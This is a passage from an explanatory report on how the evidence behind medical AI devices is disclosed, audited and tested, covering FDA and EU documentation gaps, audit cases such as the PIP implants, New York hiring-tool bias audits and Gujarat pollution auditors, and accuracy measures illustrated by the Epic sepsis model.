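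In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises, and these summaries have large gaps too. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, reviewed all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. They found both sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the device flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device does not flag) for 49 devices, or 29.2%. Neither measure applies to some devices, such as those that only sharpen images, but that does not explain why only 15.5% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity.

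Reporting has improved for bias assessments but not for safety assessments. In the study of 691 devices, the share with a reported bias assessment rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 onwards, while the share with reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Over the whole period, 53.3% of summaries gave no sample size and 50.2% did not mention adherence to any international safety standard.

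### "Not published" and "not done"

None of these percentages measures how many companies skipped the work. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, EU device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. The X-ray company could therefore hold a complete file and publish nothing. Eudamed, the EU's device database, does not yet help much. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, from May 2026, describes it as unfilled and lacking detail on how makers validated their products. A notified body can see much more than the public can. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* explains that, under the AI Act, a notified body can examine the training and test data where its task requires it.

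An earlier version of Fehr and colleagues' questionnaire suggests how much companies leave unpublished. In *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, respondents answered it for three medical AI tools, which scored 67%, 67% and 59%. These scores are only roughly comparable with the median of 29.1%, because the tools and some of the questions were different. The pilot identified two main obstacles to fuller answers. One was business constraints, which suggests that companies know some things they will not disclose. The other was limited information about datasets from outside sources, so some answers may be incomplete because the company never had the details.

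Published evidence can also appear years after a product goes on sale. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, followed 85 CE-marked products and found that the share with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 39% in 2020 to 81% in 2023. Some of the new papers may report tests that the companies had already run by 2020 and others must describe later work, but the count doesn't show how many of each there are.

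The share of devices linked to publications also depends on how researchers search. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 0.9% of 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to peer-reviewed publications, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*. The study of 691 devices found publications for 39.4%, after searching two literature databases by device, manufacturer and institution. The two studies cover different periods, but their search methods probably explain much of the difference.

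For veterinary AI, missing information more plausibly means that the work was not done. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, scored the public documents of 71 products on a 25-point framework adapted from FDA guidance and found a mean score of 6.4%. The FDA does not require approval of veterinary devices before sale, so a regulator may not hold a fuller file. Some of these companies may still have private test results.

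A hospital choosing a product can make little use of evidence it cannot see. One proposed remedy is the model card, a short published description of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes an example model card and an example public summary that contains a model card. Clinical AI developers do not yet use model cards widely, according to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (October 2026).

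A good card for the invented tool would show that the 92% came from emergency patients, and a radiologist who read it would see at once that the figure might not apply to GP referrals. But the company writes its own card, and a reader cannot easily tell when it has left out an unfavourable result.

### Whether certification predicts better systems

Some companies present a certificate for their whole management system, such as one to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical device makers, or ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. A certificate is evidence that an auditor found the required procedures in place. Because the documentation studies mainly count what companies disclose, they do not show whether certified companies make more accurate tools or have fewer incidents.

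To find out whether certified companies make better tools, researchers would have to run tools from certified and uncertified companies on the same independent images, or compare the tools' incidents per use. A fair comparison group for ISO 13485 would be hard to find, because device law already requires manufacturers to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so a comparison would be easier, but well-run companies may be more likely to seek the certificate and might have made better tools anyway.

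Incident counts could mislead, since a company with good complaint procedures will hear about and report more of its failures. In the FDA study, 38.9% of devices with reported adverse events also had recalls, compared with 4.0% of the others. Either dangerous devices or companies that look harder for faults would produce this pattern. One recall was for insufficient documentation of quality procedures, and the study lists no patient harm linked to it.

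Without a good comparison of this kind, a hospital should not treat either certificate as a substitute for test results. It can reasonably use a certificate to decide which suppliers to question first, because a company with no procedure for handling complaints is unlikely to correct its software quickly.

### What the records can prove alone

Process evidence is sufficient when the claim is about process. If the law requires a written procedure for managing data, the document proves that the company has one. Dated minutes, if genuine, prove that a review took place. Following EN 18286 gives a company a presumption of conformity for duties of this kind.

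The company needs to test the tool on GP patients before it can claim that the tool marks 90% of cancers in them, and it needs to measure when these patients are diagnosed before it can claim that they are diagnosed earlier. Good records make those results easier to believe. They can show, for example, that the company kept its 4,000 test images separate from the images it used for training. If the company cannot show this, the 92% is much weaker evidence, because the model may have been trained on some of the test images.

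## Audits and certification

The X-ray company's records are more convincing if somebody else has compared them with what the company actually does. An auditor does this by gathering evidence, comparing it with set criteria and reporting any mismatch. A certificate is a formal statement, usually valid for a few years, that a company or product met the criteria.

### How an audit works

An auditor checking whether a company handles complaints properly first sets the scope, meaning the products, offices and period to examine, and the criteria, such as a law, a standard, an ethical code or the company's own written procedure. These choices limit what the result can show. A clean audit of complaint handling is not evidence that the company's software finds cancers, and a company audited against its own procedure can pass even if that procedure requires little.

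Next, the auditor arranges access to the complaints log, to the staff who answer the phone and, ideally, to a few hospitals that can confirm whether their complaints reached the log. Reading every file usually takes too long, so the auditor reads a sample. If the company mishandled 20 of 400 complaints, an auditor who reads 20 files at random has about a 35% chance of missing all the mishandled ones. Reading 55 files brings that chance below 5%. These figures apply only if the files are chosen at random, not by the company.

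The auditor then tests the sample by comparing each file with the procedure and asking staff what they did. Some auditors also submit a made-up complaint to see how the company handles it. For each failure, the auditor should report the unmet criterion, the evidence and how serious the failure is. The company explains the cause and corrects it, and the auditor comes back to check the correction.

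Audits also differ in who carries them out. In an internal audit, the company's own staff know where to look and can see almost everything, but their managers may not welcome bad news. A hospital can audit the company as a customer, before buying or under the contract. Its patients bear the risk, so it has good reason to want the truth, but a small hospital may lack the expertise and bargaining power to obtain the test data. Many hospitals can rely on the same report from an independent auditor, such as a notified body. Independent auditors belong to neither side, but the audited company usually chooses and pays them.

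### What access allows an auditor to conclude

An audit can examine a company's procedures, by checking whether staff do what the documents require, or a system's behaviour, by running the software and recording the results. Good procedures do not guarantee a good tool, and a tool can do well in a test even if its maker has no reliable way of checking the next version.

In both kinds of audit, the conclusions an auditor can draw depend on their access. Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

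| What the auditor can use | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The company's public claims are consistent with each other | The company left out bad results |
| The software, run on the auditor's own images | This version marks a certain share of the cancers in those images | Hospitals use another version or see different patients |
| Technical file, training images and test images | The 92% is reproducible, and the listed training images include none of the test images | The file is incomplete or false |
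| Program code and model parameters | The code contains no visible fault such as the swapped marks | The model fails on kinds of image that nobody tried |
| Staff interviews, business records and unannounced visits | Daily practice matches the file | Several people are hiding the same thing |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. At the lower of its four "AI Assurance Levels", auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including systems that only its staff use. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice and thought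 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

### The PIP breast implants

A deception of this kind went undetected for years at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010, the French authority found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. About 300,000 women had received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

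The documents that TÜV Rheinland assessed may well have described a good quality system, but they did not describe what went into the implants. An auditor who reads only such documents and announces each visit in advance is unlikely to find that out.

One of the patients, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim, and one reasoned that announced visits were enough when nobody had reason to suspect the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the device law of the time required.

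The EU court held that a notified body was allowed, but had no general duty, to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The body did have to act with due diligence, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take every step necessary to establish whether the certificate could remain in force. This duty is a weak safeguard against fraud, because an auditor who never looks at devices or invoices may never see such evidence.

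The Court of Justice held that the purpose of notified bodies' involvement in the procedure is to protect patients, and that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from a body that fails in its duties. The Court did not clear TÜV Rheinland of responsibility, although DW reported that it had.

The 2017 device regulation, adopted two months after the judgment, made the inspections stricter. Notified bodies must now audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, they must also visit unannounced and test a sample of devices or of items from the production line. For devices in the highest risk class, which includes breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials bought or produced match the number of finished devices. Schmitt had said that a similar check would have exposed PIP.

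An auditor could check whether a company had swapped the software it submitted for assessment for a different version by comparing the submitted version's digital fingerprint with that of the version running in a hospital. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and exact copies of a program always produce the same one.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

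The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 45% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median. US agencies that enforce employment law generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and still comply with it. (The impact ratio is also only one of several measures of fairness, which can conflict.)

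For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as job seekers would and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor in the decision or overrules human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether that is so. Two companies that use identical software can have different obligations to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit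 cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason not to post a low ratio, because it could help somebody suing for discrimination, and such a case can cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

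Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to place the report in the 53%.

Missing data turned out to be a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Suppose that 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the tool advances 180 of the men (45%) and 160 of the women (40%). The women's impact ratio is 0.89. Another 100 applicants leave the question blank. In general, if *n* members of a group apply, *s* of them advance and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies in the range

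*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

If all 100 are women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate is 160/500, or 32%, and their ratio falls to 0.71. If it advanced them all, their rate is 52%, higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing demographic data are unlikely to belong to a single group. If those applicants have the same mix of groups as the rest, the share drops to 28%.

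Some audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or no applicants to the company that posts it. When there is too little past data, auditors may use test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which meant the audit could not show how the tool treats anyone.

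Part of the cause is that most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or how the model works. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules specify the ratios to report but leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

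Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. These are not proven, but the size of the gap suggests that the department was not checking the audits carefully. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

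### An experiment with pollution auditors

Employers in New York hire their own auditors, just as PIP chose its notified body. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must have an annual audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants.

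About half the plants kept the existing system, in which each plant hired and paid an auditor. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper set of measurements cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
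- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to check a sample of plants in the old system, which the auditors did not expect. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, and pollution from the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

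Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the result cannot be due to better auditors joining the new system. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

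Gujarat's old system of plant audits had rules that people often propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still invented readings, which is a good reason to doubt that qualifications and rotation can protect an AI audit when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

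It is less clear that Gujarat's solution would work for AI. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat an auditor's reading with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. A regulator could repeat a test of the X-ray tool even more exactly, by running the same version on the same images, but there is no legal limit for missed cancers. An assessment of a company's safety culture is harder to repeat. Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors behind all of New York's published audits of hiring tools, which are among the simpler systems to audit.

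Gujarat's regulator also used its powers to cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits in the year before the study, so a truthful report could lead to a serious penalty. If New York had assigned auditors at random without changing how it enforced the law, employers would have had less reason to fix a biased tool than Gujarat's plants had to comply.

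### New rules for AI auditors

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must, from January 2028, have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply with the Act. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

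The companies partly write the criteria for their own audits. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that auditors check whether the company meets its own standards. A company with a vague framework could therefore receive a clean report more easily than one that made precise commitments, although anyone can read the framework and criticise it.

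In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). At the federal level, OpenAI has endorsed a measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

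Brundage and colleagues would go further, requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving between audit and industry jobs, and hold an accreditation that they can lose. They would put auditors under a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Results from Gujarat suggest that reducing this dependence matters more than disclosure. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and could gain business from such rules, but that does not make the proposals wrong.

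An auditor who tests the software, reads the records and interviews staff has to charge far more than one who only checks documents. For a company as small as the X-ray firm, the fuller audit could take a large share of its budget. Illinois avoids most of this problem by exempting companies with lower revenue. It also makes sense to match the depth of the audit to the possible harm. Cutting the price without reducing the scope is worse, because it encourages auditors to skip work, as in Gujarat, where plants paid for measurements that auditors often never took.

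Companies also worry about trade secrets and security, because a full description of a model's safeguards could help competitors or attackers. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. They propose letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers on similar terms. These concerns are therefore a stronger argument against publishing everything than against showing it to an auditor.

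Illinois requires auditors to have access to all necessary materials and to follow the developer's confidentiality rules. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version (DLA Piper, 2026). The state may therefore be unable to check whether a company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. A right to inspect the full report in confidence would solve this without revealing anything to competitors.

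Even an honest, well-informed auditor's report may soon go out of date. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that a finding lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. Under this proposal, a certificate for the X-ray tool would name the software version the auditor tested and would lapse when the company replaced the model.

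## Tests on existing data

The maker of the X-ray tool, or an auditor with access to it, can run the software on stored images. Because the data already exist, these retrospective tests take days rather than years and expose no patient to a new risk. They supply most of the clinical evidence for medical AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 device summaries. Of the 305 that stated how the makers collected their data, 252 reported purely retrospective data.

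### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose GPs refer 10,000 adults for a chest X-ray and 100 of them have lung cancer. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, so it marks 90 of the 100 cancers. Its specificity is also 90%, so it leaves 8,910 of the 9,900 people without cancer unmarked and wrongly marks the other 990.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not marked | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
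| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A radiologist looking at a marked image wants to know how likely the patient is to have cancer. This is the positive predictive value, and here it is 90/1,080, or about 8%. The negative predictive value, the share of unmarked patients who don't have cancer, is 8,910/8,920, or 99.9%, which is only slightly better than the 99% that a tool would score if it never marked anything.

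Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If a proportion *p* of patients have cancer, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

In an emergency department where 5% of patients have lung cancer, about 32% of the same tool's alarms would be correct. A company that quoted this figure to a hospital serving GP patients would mislead it, even if sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups. For half the alarms among GP patients to be correct, with no more cancers missed, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99%.

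Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a false alarm. If a radiologist takes a second look and dismisses the mark, 990 false alarms take up some time. If each one leads to a CT scan, 990 people receive a dose of radiation and spend a few weeks worrying.

The company can also trade one kind of error for the other. The tool scores how suspicious each image looks and shows a mark if the score is above a threshold the company chooses. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every threshold produces a curve, and researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient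 with cancer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC is convenient for comparing models, but it covers all thresholds, including ones no hospital would use, while a hospital has to work at one. It also does not depend on how common the disease is. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will normally have an AUC of at least 0.9, yet 92% of its alarms in the GP example are false.

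### How much could be luck

If the company tests its tool on 50 cancers and the tool finds 45, the measured sensitivity is 90%. Another 50 cancers might have given 84% or 94%. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For 45 out of 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. For 450 out of 500, it runs from 87% to 92%. (When a test produces no errors at all, the rule of three gives the limit.)

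The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cancers in the archive. An archive of 4,000 X-rays with 50 cancers gives no more precise an estimate than an archive of 500 X-rays with 50 cancers. Among the FDA summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 30 of 300 patients had the disease and the device found 27, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 74% to 97%, so the device could be rather poor or excellent.

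A confidence interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes the sample was drawn at random from the patients the claim is about. If the claim extends beyond emergency patients, collecting ten times as many emergency X-rays would narrow the interval without correcting the bias in the estimate.

### How an archive can flatter a tool

Leakage occurs when a model gets information during development or testing that it would not have in real use. In the simplest case, a patient has one X-ray in the training set and another in the test set. The model may then recognise that patient's ribs rather than the tumour. Splitting the archive by patient instead of by image prevents this. In a subtler case, an X-ray taken after diagnosis may show a clip left by a biopsy. A model can learn to find the clip, but the patients the tool is supposed to help will not have one.

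Developers can also leak information by using the test set too often. Suppose they try 20 versions of the tool, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 50 cancers and report the best result. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one version found 48 or more cancers, which would let the company advertise a sensitivity of at least 96%. The inflation is smaller in practice because versions tend to miss the same cancers. Developers can prevent it by keeping a final test set that nobody uses until the tool is finished.

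Some archives contain unusually easy cases. In the FDA study, 63 of the 368 devices with a stated study type were evaluated in case-control studies, in which researchers pick some patients known to have the disease and others known not to have it. If they pick only patients with large tumours or perfectly healthy lungs, they leave out the small nodules and old scars that make X-rays hard to read. An archive may also omit blurred images, which may well occur in clinical use.

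The reference labels that researchers use to mark the tool right or wrong can be faulty too. Suppose an archive contains 100 cancers, but the original radiologists reported only 80, and the researchers took their labels from those reports. The tool flags 76 of the 80 reported cancers and 8 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. Its true sensitivity is 84%, but the researchers will report 95% and count the other 8 cancers as false alarms. Better labels come from biopsies, CT scans or a cancer registry checked a year or two later. CT scans alone are not enough if only the patients with suspicious X-rays had them, because the missed cancers would stay hidden.

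An average can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. If the tool finds 76 of 80 tumours in open lung but only 14 of 20 behind the heart, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. To find the problem, somebody has to record where each tumour was and split the results by location, because splitting them by age and sex would not reveal it. Chance also makes estimates for small groups less certain. If the tool finds 9 of 10 cancers in one group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%.

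External validation reveals many of these faults by testing a model on data from places or periods not used in its development. Another hospital's archive contains different patients and scanners, and usually none of the training images. However, external validation does not reveal bad labels if the second hospital labels its images in the same way, and a model that succeeds at one outside hospital may still fail at the next.

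### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation in medical AI tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold the model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it to score patients' risk repeatedly during their stay. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but outsiders had published little about the model.

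*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total). About 12% of the hospitalisations with alerts involved sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, for whom an alert might have made the most difference.

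Epic disputed the findings and argued that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Choosing another threshold would have changed the numbers of missed cases and false alerts, but not the AUC, which covers every threshold. The choice of threshold therefore doesn't explain the gap between the study's AUC of 0.63 and Epic's own figures. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which probably explains part of the gap. The study also covered only one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere.

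In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before use. It also made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Relying on those orders is an example of leakage, because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. A model that uses them can look accurate in a retrospective test without adding to what the doctor already knows. The 2021 figures describe the old version and should not be used to judge the new one, which needs its own tests.

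### What the FDA and EU assessors accept

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company needs data showing that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The X-ray company could choose as its predicate an earlier tool that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, and show that its own device is similarly accurate on archived images. It might add a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same images with and without its device.

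This saves companies from proving again what earlier products have already shown. But Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Small losses in performance could accumulate in the same way. If reviewers accepted five successive devices, each two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% without any single step looking alarming.

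A company without a suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, where it must show directly that the device is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA then creates a new device category with its own requirements, and other companies can later use the device as their predicate. Premarket approval requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Of the 691 devices in the FDA study, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

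*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of the devices reviewed had a retrospective clinical analysis, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial and 22.8% reported no clinical testing. The last group relied on technical or clinical similarity to a predicate. The share without clinical testing was highest, at 57.1%, among the seven devices that went through the "special" 510(k) procedure. Companies use that procedure for changes to their own products, so some of those seven may have needed little new evidence.

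EU law has no direct counterpart to 510(k). Every manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which begins with a plan stating what the device should achieve and which data would show it. The manufacturer then gathers published studies, its own results and any data on equivalent devices, judges their quality and writes a report, which it must keep up to date after the device goes on sale. Equivalence is harder to establish than in the United States because the manufacturer has to show that the two devices have no clinically significant differences and needs sufficient access to the other device's data, which a competitor has little reason to provide.

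Guidance on software from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (2020), a committee of national authorities, divides the evidence into three parts. The X-ray company would first show that the shadows its tool is meant to detect are associated with lung cancer, probably from published research. It would then show that the software detects them accurately and reliably. Finally, it would show that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients. Archived images can provide a lot of evidence for the second part and some for the third. If the company believes clinical data are not appropriate for its device, it may rely on other tests, but it has to justify doing so.

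### Counting the trials behind cleared devices

In an August 2026 analysis in *PLOS Digital Health*, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 of 1,357 AI devices to registered trials, but only three to trials of patient outcomes. For 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Twenty-five trials had no more than 500 participants, and only nine reported any results for subgroups. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

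These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers searched. Their software scanned the FDA's online device summaries for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, and looked for papers linked to those numbers. They also ran an automated literature search for device names combined with words such as "mortality". But a trial could enter the count of 34 only if the FDA's summary cited its registration number. Summaries describe the evidence a company had when it applied, so they would usually omit trials that began after the device went on sale, which is when many companies and hospitals would run an outcome trial. The search would also miss trials listed only in other countries' registries, and the researchers could not open every summary.

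The study of 691 devices provides a rough check. It covered about half as many devices but found 53 with at least some prospective data, including data from studies without a registration number, and six with a randomised trial. The figures of 34 and three are therefore best read as minimums. The broad conclusion would hold even if the search had found only one outcome trial in ten, because the true share would still be about 2%.

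A missing trial does not show that a device is unsafe, because a device whose outcomes nobody has measured could be helping patients, harming them or making no difference. Some products need no outcome trial because their claims are modest, such as measuring the volume of the heart faster than a technician can. The researchers did not examine devices without AI, so their figures cannot show whether AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices of similar risk.

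Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% were recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. This suggests that testing before sale missed some faults, but a recall does not always mean that a patient was harmed. They also cite the Epic model, but Epic sold it without FDA clearance, so it is a poor example of clearance failing.

The analysis is stronger as an argument about benefit. A hospital usually can't find out from published studies whether a product will help its patients live longer or spend less time in hospital. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies should, at a minimum, have to test a device on diverse existing datasets before clearance and report the patients' demographics. Prospective studies would follow.

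### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The accuracy measures above suit a tool that takes one kind of image and returns marks, but a chatbot that advises patients can receive almost any question and can answer the same question differently each time. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It changes no policy, sets no requirements for evidence, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

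*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's view that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical when the range of both is so large. The agency therefore looked to how medicine evaluates doctors. Doctors sit exams, practise under supervision and undergo further checks later, without being tested on every possible patient.

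How much evidence a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing somebody to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. Among the FDA's examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the scale of harm, while advising a patient how to adjust insulin is high, even though the software only provides words in both cases. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive.

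Conversations complicate this, because a chatbot may begin with general information and gradually start telling the patient what to do. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for clinicians, since patients are less able to judge an answer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

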